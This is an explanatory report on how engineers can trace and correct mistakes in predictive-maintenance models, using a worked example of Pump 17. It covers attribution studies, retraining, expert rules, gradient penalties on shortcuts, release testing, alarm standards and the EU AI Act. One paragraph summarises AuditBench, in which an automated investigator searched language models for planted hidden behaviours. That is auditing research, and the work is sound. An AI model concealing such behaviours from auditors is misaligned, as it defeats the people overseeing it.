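More recent work has strengthened the case against attributions. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish cats from dogs. In one version of the training data, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third version, it appeared on none. The model trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut. Its score on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog.

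All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for every model, including the one that had never seen a watermark in training. If attributions revealed what a model had learned, they should have highlighted the watermark mainly for the model that had learned to use it. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The attributions resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter. Attribution methods might likewise highlight a sharp spike in a vibration recording whether or not the model used it, though nobody has shown this for maintenance data.

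The favourable result closest to sensor data involves audio. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise emotions from speech recordings with coughs added as a misleading cue. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a similar scale. But a model trained on the original recordings also gave some importance to an added cough, so a highlighted cough doesn't prove that a model learned the shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) instead traced predictions to parts of particular training examples, and report that this exposed shortcuts in images that ordinary attributions had missed.

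The best industrial example of a successful search comes from Kauffmann and colleagues, who examined a detector that looks for defects in product photographs and appeared to work well. By explaining its outputs in terms of frequencies, they found that it relied partly on fine detail unrelated to the defects. They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the image quality had improved. A plant that changes how it filters its vibration signals could face the same problem. But Kauffmann and colleagues were specialists looking for such a flaw, with a method adapted to the purpose.

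Experimenting with the model may be more productive than studying explanations of it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated investigator on language models with planted hidden behaviours. The investigator succeeded most often with tools that tried many different prompts, while tools for inspecting a model's internal workings helped only with some of the easier models. The equivalent for Pump 17 is to rerun the maintenance model with one reading changed at a time.

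None of these studies gave maintenance staff a wrong recommendation and measured whether an explanation helped them find its cause. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that tests of attributions with experts on deployed tasks remain rare in general. A plant could run a small test by shifting the temperature readings in a copy of last year's data and asking engineers to find the change, giving only half of them explanations. Good results would still need confirmation on real faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that, for language models, a tool that succeeds on planted flaws may not succeed on naturally occurring ones.

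## How corrections change the model

Once an engineer has traced a wrong recommendation to the model itself, someone has to correct it. Corrections range from adjusting one number to changing which inputs the model relies on. The more elaborate corrections can repair mistakes that the simple ones can't, but they require more of the expert and are harder to test.

### Moving the threshold

To choose a new threshold, an analyst collects past scores along with what inspectors found. For each candidate threshold, the analyst counts the faults caught and the false alarms, puts a price on both, and picks the cheapest option. Finally, the analyst checks the chosen threshold on data from later months that was not used to choose it.

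Suppose raising the invented plant's threshold from 30% to 40% would cut alarms from 67 to 45 and faults caught from 18 to 16. If an inspection costs €500 and catching a fault saves €10,000, the plant would save €11,000 on 22 inspections and lose €20,000 on two missed faults. If an inspection costs €5,000, it would save €110,000 and still lose €20,000.

The crew can test a higher alarm threshold using the findings from a representative sample of alarms. To test a lower threshold, the crew also has to inspect some pumps that raised no alarm.

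A threshold typically fails because it treats all alarms with the same score alike. Pump 17 scored 50%, so a threshold of 40% would leave its false alarm in place, while a threshold of 55% would remove it but also suppress the alarm for every real fault that scored below 55%. Moving the threshold changes the number of alarms but not how the model ranks the pumps. If hot products cause undamaged pumps to rank as high as damaged ones, no threshold can separate them.

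### Retraining on new labels

Retraining can change the ranking. An engineer removes the records with bad sensor readings, adds the latest inspection findings as labels, holds out some of the data for testing, and retrains the model on the rest. The engineer then tests the old and new models on the held-out data. The engineer should split the data by machine and date, because two recordings of one worn bearing on consecutive days are nearly identical. If one were used for training and the other for testing, the test would make the model look better than it is.

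This method needs many findings from both sound machines and the much rarer damaged ones, and its labels must be free of the biases caused by inspecting only some alarms.

Retraining can also teach the model a false pattern, as it would if the readings from Pump 17's misplaced probe stayed in the data. Another common failure is forgetting, where the new model can no longer recognize a fault that the old one could. If the plant changed its grease two years ago, the engineer has a good reason to train only on data from after the change. But if the last cracked shaft was four years ago, the training data will have no example of one.

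### Choosing which cases to label

Inspections are expensive, so a plant may want to use them on the cases that would improve the model most. Active learning aims to find those cases. Teso and Kersting (2018) describe the standard procedure in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*. The software fits a model to a small set of labelled cases, then searches a large pool of unlabelled ones for the case likely to be most informative, often the one closest to the model's dividing line. An expert labels that case, the software adds it to the training set and refits the model, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

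A plant has plenty of unlabelled readings. It also needs a crew that can inspect a chosen pump promptly, before the bearing's condition changes.

This procedure typically misses mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. If a model has wrongly learned that a certain electrical noise means a fault, it gives every pump with that noise a high score, and the software never selects those pumps for labelling. Adding a few randomly chosen pumps to each round gives the crew a chance to find such mistakes. Teso and Kersting also point out that experts mostly see cases the model is likely to get wrong, which is a poor basis for judging how far to trust it.

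### Adding an expert's rule

An expert who knows why a prediction was wrong can state the reason as a rule, instead of waiting for the model to learn it from enough labels. Nikitin and Kaski let experts do this in their system for predicting problems on companies' computers.

Their software takes measurements from each computer every two hours. It summarises one stretch of time and predicts whether the computer will produce an unusual number of errors and warnings in the next. An automatic search found that summarising about 32 hours and predicting the following 120 worked best. The model is a form of gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The software combines the engineers' rules with the model in two steps:

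R(x) = ζ( Σᵢ θᵢ × sim(xᵢ, x) × fᵢ(x) )

C(x) = α × M(x) + (1 − α) × R(x)

Here *fᵢ* is the output of rule *i*, from 0 for a healthy computer to 1 for one that needs immediate attention. *xᵢ* is the case that prompted the rule, and "sim" measures how closely the current case resembles it, so a rule has the most effect on similar machines. Each rule has a weight θ, and ζ is a smoothing function such as an average. *M* is the model's own score, and α determines how much that score counts compared with the rules.

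The choice of α can determine whether a correction clears a false alarm and whether it also suppresses a real one. Suppose the plant has a single rule, which returns 0.1 when the product is hot, and the similarity and the weight are both 1. With α at 0.7, Pump 17's score falls from 0.50 to 0.38, and the false alarm stays. With α at 0.4, the score falls to 0.26 and the alarm clears. But the score of a pump with a damaged bearing and the same hot product would also fall, from 0.55 to 0.28, and that pump would raise no alarm. Nikitin and Kaski note that the combined score is useful for ranking machines but isn't a calibrated probability, so a plant that adds rules should also reconsider its threshold.

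They first tested the method on a simulator so that other researchers could repeat the experiment. It models 1,000 computers, with 12 measurements for each at 100 points in time. Each computer declines at its own rate, and its measurements drift from normal to abnormal patterns as a failure approaches. Small decision trees trained on about three quarters of the training data stood in for human experts. Adding their rules raised the F1 score from 0.34 to 0.57.

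The gain on real data was much smaller. Nikitin and Kaski used 21 days of records from 1,075 computers at one company, with rules from human engineers:

| Number of rules | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.81 |

The scores varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, so the improvement from 20 rules is probably real, but the improvement from five may not be. The benefit may have been overstated in the simulator because its base model was weak and its experts had learned directly from the correct answers. Real engineers have only their experience, and their first three rules did not help by this measure.

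Nikitin and Kaski then put the system into use on thousands of computers at dozens of companies, where it had run for a year without technical problems when they published. Engineers receive a daily list of computers, ranked by score, with columns for the rules that apply to each. The researchers estimate that the system could cut support requests by up to 50% in the long term. This is a projection from one company, where users made about six requests a day and the system found more than three problems a day. They didn't count requests before and after the system was introduced, or compare the system in use with and without the rules.

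Rules typically fail because the conditions they were written for change. If the plant stops making the hot product but reuses its product code, the rule will needlessly lower scores until somebody deletes it. A rule also adjusts the score without correcting the model's mistake, so wherever the rule doesn't apply, the model gives temperature as much weight as before.

### Penalising a wrong reason

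In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects the model's reasons as well as its answers, which changes what the model relies on. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) developed an early version for neural networks. One motivating example was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care, so it could be dangerous to use even if it was accurate on its training data.

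The procedure begins with ordinary training. The software then displays explanations for some of the predictions, and an expert marks any input that should not have mattered. Finally, the software trains the model again to minimise this quantity:

L = prediction error + λ × Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂f(xₙ)/∂x_d )²

The derivative measures the influence of input *d* in example *n*, meaning how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. *A* is 1 where the expert has marked the input as irrelevant and 0 everywhere else. The penalty therefore grows with the square of the influence of the marked inputs, and λ determines how much it counts against prediction error. (Ross and colleagues apply the derivative to the logarithms of the model's probabilities and add a small penalty on all the weights.)

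A case with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose a workshop damages bearings on purpose to obtain training data, and its power supply adds a 50 Hz electrical hum to every recording of a damaged bearing. The healthy recordings have no hum. Let *v* be 1 if a recording contains the bearing's defect frequency and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h* do the same for the hum. The model is linear:

s = w₁v + w₂h

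In training, *v* and *h* are either both 1, with a correct score of 1, or both 0, with a correct score of 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly. A training method that penalises large weights will minimise w₁² + w₂², which sets each weight to 0.5. At the plant, a real fault without hum then scores 0.5. A healthy pump next to a noisy cable also scores 0.5, so no threshold can tell the two apart.

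If an expert marks the hum as irrelevant, the influence to penalise is w₂, and the loss for the faulty recordings becomes:

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λw₂²

For any λ above zero, the only way to bring this down to zero is to set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0. The real fault now scores 1 and the sound pump scores 0. The table also includes an expert who marks the wrong input:

| Correction | Weights (vibration, hum) | Staged fault with hum | Real fault without hum | Sound pump with hum |
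|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on hum | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty on vibration, by mistake | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding one recording of a real fault without hum and retraining as usual would also have produced the right weights. But an expert can mark the hum in an afternoon, while a plant may wait months for such a fault to occur.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without a correction, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the researchers penalised the influence of the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained on ordinary digits. The method needs an expert to specify which inputs are irrelevant, which can be hard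 when single readings mean little to a person.

A badly chosen λ is a typical cause of failure. If λ is too small, the model still relies on the wrong reason. If it is far too large, the penalty outweighs the prediction error so heavily that the model does no better than guessing. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size.

They also suggest a method for cases where nobody knows which reason is wrong. The software trains a model, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first one used most, and repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that rely on different inputs. At the plant, a technician could reject the model that depends on hum, even if they hadn't suspected the hum beforehand.

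### Correcting reasons with extra examples

Teso and Kersting introduced the name "explanatory interactive learning" and combined the idea with active learning. In their procedure, the software shows the expert a selected case with the model's prediction and an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, a case ordinary active learning cannot handle, the expert marks the parts that should not have counted.

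The software creates counterexamples from each mark, which are copies of the case with the marked part changed and the same label. For the hum, it would copy a recording of a damaged bearing, replace the hum with random levels, and label every copy "damaged". This works with any type of model, whereas Ross and colleagues' penalty requires one whose derivatives the software can compute.

On pictures of clothing with misleading patches, adding one counterexample per training picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and adding more raised it above 85%. However, the researchers generated the corrections automatically and assumed they were correct and complete. In another test, counterexamples barely affected a model that was poorly suited to learning the simple rule in question, so an expert's corrections can't make up for a model of the wrong type.

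In a small questionnaire, 17 students watched a model's answers improve over five rounds of a task with nine black-and-white squares. Without explanations, 35% believed that the model had learned the right rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they didn't, although the answers were the same in all three cases. Explanations can therefore help people notice when a model gives right answers for the wrong reason, at least in this task.

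### Machine recordings and the press experiment

A mark on a picture covers a place, but hum runs through an entire recording and can't be marked at one moment. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, address this with a method called RioT. It uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each moment influenced the prediction, then applies a Fourier transform to those influences to obtain a value for each frequency. An expert can mark moments, frequencies or both:

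L = prediction error + λ₁ × (influence of marked moments)² + λ₂ × (influence of marked frequencies)²

The software averages both penalties over all the recordings. A shortcut (a misleading pattern that predicts the right answer in training) often appears in the same place each time, so one mark can apply to many recordings.

The most relevant test used an industrial press that punches and shapes metal parts. A sensor above the punch recorded the force during 2,264 strokes, at six speeds from 80 to 225 strokes a minute. For half of the series, the researchers changed the stiffness of a spring in the tool, which made the parts tear. The model had to recognise these defective runs. The task is close to maintenance because the defect was in the machine's tooling, although the researchers caused it deliberately.

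Speed changes the force curve but not the quality of the parts. The researchers trained the model on normal runs at the three lower speeds and defective runs at the three higher ones, then tested it on the opposite combination, where its accuracy was 66%. An expert had identified four stretches of the curve that vary with speed. Penalising the model for relying on two of them raised accuracy to 78%, and penalising it for all four raised accuracy to 82%. Results varied by five or six percentage points between runs of the corrected models, so the benefit of including the last two stretches is uncertain.

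When the training data instead included normal and defective runs at the same speeds, accuracy was 95% without any correction. The test runs were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but the correction seems to have recovered only about half the loss. A plant that can record the missing combinations should do so before asking experts to mark curves.

Kraus and colleagues also added artificial shortcuts to public datasets and generated the marks by software. These results, like those from the press, are for one basic type of network:

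| Data and shortcut | No correction | Corrected | Trained without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, speed | 66% | 82% | 95% |
| Fault Detection A, pattern at one point in time | 74% | 93% | 99% |
| Fault Detection A, added frequency | 87% | 90% | 99% |
| Ford B, added frequency | 60% | 65% | 76% |
| Sleep, both kinds of shortcut | 10% | 48% | 62% |

In the last experiment, penalising only the pattern in time gave an accuracy of 24%, and penalising only the frequency gave 4%. The model had switched to the other shortcut. An expert who removes one wrong reason should recheck the explanations before assuming that the model now uses the right one.

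Marking 5% of the Fault Detection A recordings raised accuracy from 74% to 88%, which suggests that experts don't need to mark everything. A simpler remedy is to stop training as soon as accuracy on shortcut-free data stops improving. On the same data, this worked almost as well as RioT, reaching 91% accuracy, but with a different network it reached only 67%, compared with 98% for RioT.

The researchers chose λ using separate data, which did not contain the shortcut in the tests with artificial shortcuts. A plant would have no such data if every recording of a fault there contained hum. RioT also handles only one sensor at a time so far. In the conference version, *Right on Time* (2025), Kraus and colleagues add that rules or large pretrained models could supply the marks instead of people, but warn that automated marks may have their own biases.

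Later research has also tried to detect the shortcuts. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) added a spike to the first reading of every training recording in one category. On one dataset, this lowered test accuracy from 90% to 49%. Their detector measures the average influence of each moment and raises a warning if a single moment accounts for more than 15% of the total. It identified the affected category in 19 of 24 models trained with the spike and gave no warning for models trained without it. But it would probably miss a hum, because a hum's influence is spread over the whole recording.

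*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025) describes a method that groups the recurring patterns a model relies on. For an accurate model of the press data, the method picked out features that experts consider important, while two rival methods picked out the background. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to guide developers in improving an industrial model. Developers make these corrections before release, rather than operators making them afterwards.

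### Testing a correction before release

An expert can be wrong about which signal is irrelevant. Suppose a technician marks 50 Hz as electrical hum on every pump. On a pump that turns 3,000 times a minute, or 50 times a second, an unbalanced shaft also vibrates at 50 Hz, so the penalty would hide the imbalance along with the hum. Kraus and colleagues found that RioT still worked well when up to 10% of the marks were wrong, but they placed the wrong marks at random. A technician's mistaken belief would affect every recording in the same way, which is likely to do more harm.

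The main protection is a fixed test set of past failures. The plant keeps recordings from, say, 40 confirmed failures out of training, covering every type of machine and fault. Each new version of the model is tested on these recordings at its proposed threshold. If it misses a failure that the current version catches, somebody has to find out why before release. The set should also include recordings of healthy machines in difficult conditions, such as Pump 17 pumping a hot product, to test for false alarms.

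A model can lose the ability to detect a rare fault while its total score stays high. If it catches 38 of 40 failures, the two it misses may be the only cracked shafts in the test set, so the engineer should examine each type of fault separately. Small samples limit what this can prove. If a test includes three cracked shafts, a model that misses half of all cracked shafts has a one in eight chance of catching all three. Even a model that catches all 40 failures could be missing up to 7% of such failures in general (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

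The test set also has to include cases in which the suspected shortcut is absent. In the hum example, all three models score perfectly on the workshop's recordings, including the one with the mistaken penalty. Ross and colleagues warn that validation data with the same misleading signal as the training data may not predict later accuracy well. Engineers also should not try dozens of versions on the fixed set and release the one that scores highest, because its score may be due to luck.

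Corrections may also reflect one crew's habits. If most reports come from a night crew that checks bearings by touch and never opens the housing, retraining will teach the model to predict that crew's findings. To check for this, an engineer can train the model without one crew's records and test how well it predicts that crew's findings. Poor results show that the crews disagree, and a second inspection of the same bearings can show which crew is right.

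Nikitin and Kaski's system does something similar when a new company joins. It ranks the existing companies by how closely their data resemble the newcomer's. It tests each company's rules as a group on the newcomer's past data, keeps the groups that improve predictions, and then tests the remaining rules one at a time. The researchers caution that choosing among many combinations of rules takes a lot of data, because some will improve predictions on past data by chance.

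Past data can't cover everything, so the next step is to run the new model beside the old one. Both score the same live readings, but only the old model raises alarms. The crew can save effort by inspecting only the pumps on which they disagree, since the others don't help to decide between them. Suppose that over 1,000 pump-weeks the models agree on 44 alarms, the old model alone flags another 23, and the new model alone flags another six. The crew carries out 29 extra checks:

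| | Flagged only by the old model | Flagged only by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1 | 2 |
| Sound pumps | 22 | 4 |

Luck could easily explain why the new model caught one more fault than the old one, but it could hardly explain why it raised only four false alarms against the old model's 22. The plant would have good evidence that the correction removes false alarms, and no sign yet that it suppresses real ones. This comparison would not reveal faults that both models miss.

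Some problems will appear only after release, so the plant needs a way to return to the old version, known as a rollback. It has to keep the old model together with its threshold, rules and feature code, because nobody has tested the old model with a new threshold. Engineers should also decide in advance what would trigger a rollback. Nikitin and Kaski monitor how many predictions a day lead to action or get a "useful" mark from the engineers, and treat a sudden change as a sign that the model needs attention. That number changes within days, whereas a missed bearing fault may take weeks to become a breakdown. After a rollback, the crew should recheck the pumps that the old model would have flagged while it was out of use, since restoring it doesn't bring back those alarms.

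## Who approves corrections, and what the law requires

Suppose a thermometer on Pump 17's housing matches the probe's reading, confirming the operator's report that the heat came from the product. The operator wants the system to ignore high temperature whenever that product is in the pump. Even a correct report shouldn't always change the system immediately, because one operator sees too few alarms to know what a general rule would hide.

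Suppressing the 31 alarms that shared a disturbed pressure reading would save the invented plant €5,500 overall, because only one of them concerned a real fault. If two of them had concerned real faults, the plant would lose €4,500. In either case, an operator who has dealt with five of these alarms will probably have seen only false ones (an 84% chance with one real fault, 70% with two). Distinguishing the two cases also requires inspection findings from the other alarms.

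### Three ways to approve a change

A plant can let operators change an alarm on the spot, send their requests to an engineer, or wait for the supplier's next release. The speeds in this table are rough guesses:

| | Immediate local change | Engineering review | Supplier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes | Days or weeks | Months |
| Main protection | The change covers one pump and expires | A second person checks past alarms and failures | The supplier tests on data from many sites |
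| Main danger | It hides a real fault on that pump | Requests pile up | The supplier misunderstands the site |
| Likely to get the blame for a missed fault | The operator | The engineer who approved it | The supplier, and whoever installed the release |

Engineers who worry about blame will refuse too many changes unless managers also count the work wasted on false alarms. If a bearing seizes after a change, the approval has an engineer's name on it, but few managers will trace the crew's extra pointless inspections back to a refusal.

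A supplier has more data, but a rule that helps one customer can harm another. At a second plant, the same temperature might nearly always mean a worn bearing.

The three arrangements work better together. An operator could silence the alarm for one batch, an engineer could decide within a week whether to make the change permanent, and the supplier could include it in the next release once the new version passes tests on past failures.

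### What alarm-management standards offer

Refineries and chemical plants had to manage unwanted alarms long before they used machine learning. The International Society of Automation (ISA) wrote a standard for this, ISA-18.2, and revised it in 2016. According to ISA, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has adopted the standard. The current international version is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

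Alarm engineers distinguish three ways to silence an alarm. An operator can "shelve" it for a limited time, after which it returns by itself. A designer can program the control system to suppress it in certain conditions, such as when a pump is switched off. Staff can also take an alarm out of service, for example while somebody repairs the sensor.

Permanent changes go through "management of change", a formal procedure for proposing, approving and recording them. ISA lists it as one step in an alarm's life cycle, along with design, operation, monitoring and audit. According to GlobalSpec's summary, IEC 62682 (*Management of alarm systems for the process industries*) includes some requirements for the procedure but doesn't prescribe a particular one, so each firm has to decide who approves changes. For records, a catalogue description of the standard mentions alarm logs, preserved histories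 and performance figures, plus a documented justification and setpoint (the threshold) for each alarm.

A maintenance firm could adopt most of this, but learned models cause difficulties. The standard covers alarms that reach operators through the control system, so a recommendation on a separate maintenance screen may fall outside it. It also leaves out methods that analyse alarms together with other event data, so a plant that wants to compare alarms with inspection findings would probably have to find its own.

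Retraining is harder to fit into an approval process. A conventional high-temperature alarm changes when someone edits its setpoint, and the edit leaves a record. A retrained model can flag different pumps even if the threshold stays at 30%. The plant should therefore treat every new model version as a change to every alarm that depends on it.

Shelving this kind of alarm also has a wider effect than shelving a conventional one. If the operator shelves Pump 17's bearing alarm because of the hot product, a sharp rise in vibration will go unreported too. Shelving only the temperature input would be safer. The software would then score the pump as if its temperature were normal, which should clear the alarm, but a modest further rise in vibration would trigger it again.

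### What the operator should hear back

Unanswered reports can damage trust, so the plant should reply even when it refuses a correction. For the hot product, the replies might look like this:

| Reply | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Same day | An engineer will review the report by 20 March |
| Decision | By the promised date | Accepted for this product, refused as a rule for all hot pumps |
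| Reason | With the decision | The thermometer matched the probe, but two other hot pumps had damaged bearings |
| Model version | With the decision, and again on release | Version 3.3, due in June; the alarm may return until then |

Software can acknowledge an operator's correction, but someone who understands the pump has to write the reason for refusing it. The reason also gives the operator a specific claim to dispute, such as that the two damaged bearings were of a different type.

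When version 3.3 arrives, the engineer can run it on the March readings and send the operator the new score. If that score is below 30%, the operator can see that the report changed the result for the same pump in the same week.

### Records that could count against their authors

The record for Pump 17 includes the operator's admission that they were only "fairly sure" and had not opened the housing. If the bearing seizes a month later, a manager could use that admission as evidence of a careless inspection. The next operator would then be tempted to write only "inspected, no damage", and engineers would lose the details that help them tell a false alarm from a missed fault.

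This is plausible but untested, since no study seems to have measured how maintenance reports change when managers use them to judge staff.

Override records are also a poor measure of skill. At the invented plant, 73% of alarms are false, so an operator who overrides alarms at random will be right 73% of the time. If every operator did this five times, about one in five would have a perfect record and four in ten would have made at least two mistakes, so ranking them by their records would mostly reward luck.

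One remedy is to replace names with codes before analysts see the reports. The codes should still identify the crew, because engineers need to check whether a correction reflects only one crew's habits. Members of small crews may still recognise each other's reports, so codes alone won't guarantee candour. Managers could also agree in writing to use reports for discipline only in cases of deliberate falsification.

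### When the EU AI Act treats a maintenance system as high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements for such software only to "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed that category and postponed the rules for it. A maintenance system can become high-risk in two ways.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through product safety law. Article 6(1), which appears in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, sets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product. A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Under the 2026 amendment, software used solely for non-safety purposes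 such as performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The other way is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that covers employment and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. The infrastructure entry concerns safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The employment entry includes systems that allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate workers.

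| Maintenance system | Probably high-risk? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Advises inspecting Pump 17 to avoid lost production | No | – |
| Prevents dangerous pressure in a vessel that needs outside assessment | Yes, as a safety component of a product | 2 August 2028 |
| Prevents dangerous pressure in a public gas network | Yes, as a safety component of infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Assigns repairs by technicians' past behaviour or personal traits | Yes, as an employment system | 2 December 2027 |
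| Assigns repairs to whichever crew is on shift | No | – |
| Ranks operators by their overrides | Yes, as an employment system | 2 December 2027 |

A plant could turn a low-risk maintenance system into a high-risk one by adding a feature that scores staff. A supplier can argue that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exception.

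The amended definition doesn't make clear whether a system "endangers" people when it fails to warn of a danger it didn't cause. For example, if Pump 17 moved a toxic liquid, the system might fail to raise an alarm before a leak that would have happened without it too.

The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where few articles apply directly, and the European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should in principle not need a second assessment under the AI Act. The requirements that the Commission must carry over include those on transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale, but not the duties of the firm that uses the system.

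High-risk systems on the market before these dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change, so a supplier could have a reason to delay a large correction to an older model.

The Act requires much less for systems that aren't high-risk. Suppliers and plants must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

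### What the Act requires for high-risk systems

The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the plant the "deployer". A plant that builds a system for its own use has both roles.

Article 13, on transparency, requires a high-risk system to be clear enough for the plant to interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier must provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known limits and human oversight arrangements. The article does not require every alarm to come with an explanation like Pump 17's table.

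Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits and detect unexpected behaviour, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also be able to interpret the system's output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and "disregard, override or reverse" it, as the copy from activeMind.legal shows. These requirements concern using or rejecting the output and don't give an operator the power to change the model.

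The plant's duties are in *Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes online. The plant must:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the supplier about its performance
- suspend use and notify the supplier or distributor and the authorities if the system may present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
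- tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using the system at work

The plant should keep logs for at least two years, because six months of logs would be too short for the year-on-year comparisons that reveal concept drift.

After the sale, the Commission's *Article 72* requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Plants may provide some of this data. The purpose, according to *Recital 155*, is to let suppliers learn from experience and correct problems in good time.

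No article of the Act obliges a supplier to adopt an operator's correction, or even to answer it. The Commission's *Article 20* comes closest, requiring a supplier to act immediately if it has reason to think that a system breaks the Act's rules. If the system presents a risk, the supplier must also investigate the causes, together with the plant that reported it, if one did. A report that the system misses every cracked shaft might trigger these duties, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but a report of a false alarm about a hot product almost certainly wouldn't.

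The law firm DLA Piper advises firms to record overrides and use patterns of disagreement to update the model. A plant that wants its supplier to do the same should put a deadline for answers in the purchase contract.

A plant could change a high-risk system itself instead of waiting for the supplier, but it might then take on the supplier's legal duties. Under Article 25, which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a firm that substantially modifies such a system counts as its provider. The original supplier must then normally share documentation, disclose known weaknesses and provide technical access. Changes that the supplier planned and assessed in advance generally don't count as substantial, so it helps to agree beforehand which thresholds and rules the plant may adjust.

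### Measuring whether the arrangement works

Five figures would show a plant whether reports lead to better alarms:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision on randomly inspected alarms | Real faults found, divided by alarms inspected, in a random sample of all alarms |
| Overrides later proved right | Overridden alarms where a prompt check found no fault, divided by all overridden alarms checked, in a random sample |
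| Time from report to answer | Median number of days until the operator receives a decision and a reason |
| Reports leading to a change | Reports that led to a change in the model, threshold, rules, sensors or data, divided by all reports |
| Missed failures after each release | Failures with no earlier alarm, per 1,000 pump-weeks on the new version |

The share of overrides proved right is easy to misread, because overrides can lose money even when most of them are right. The crew checked ten of the 37 ignored alarms and found two faults, so 80% of the overrides in the sample were right. Ignoring all 37 alarms saved €18,500 in inspections at €500 each, but it left six faults to develop, at a cost of €60,000.

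When the plant measures how long engineers take to answer reports, it should include those still waiting. If engineers answer four of ten reports in three days and leave the other six unanswered for over a month, the average for answered reports is three days, but the median for all ten is more than a month.

The share of reports that lead to a change shouldn't have a target, because reviewers could meet it by approving bad corrections. A low share may mean that engineers ignore reports, but it may also mean that operators often blame the model for faults in their own sensors or report the same problem many times.

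Missed failures are the most serious of the five and the slowest to show a pattern. At the invented plant, about two are expected per 1,000 pump-weeks. If a bad release doubled that rate, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in 1,000 pump-weeks. An engineer should therefore run the previous version of the model on the readings that preceded each missed failure. A single failure that the old version would have caught is enough reason to examine the release.
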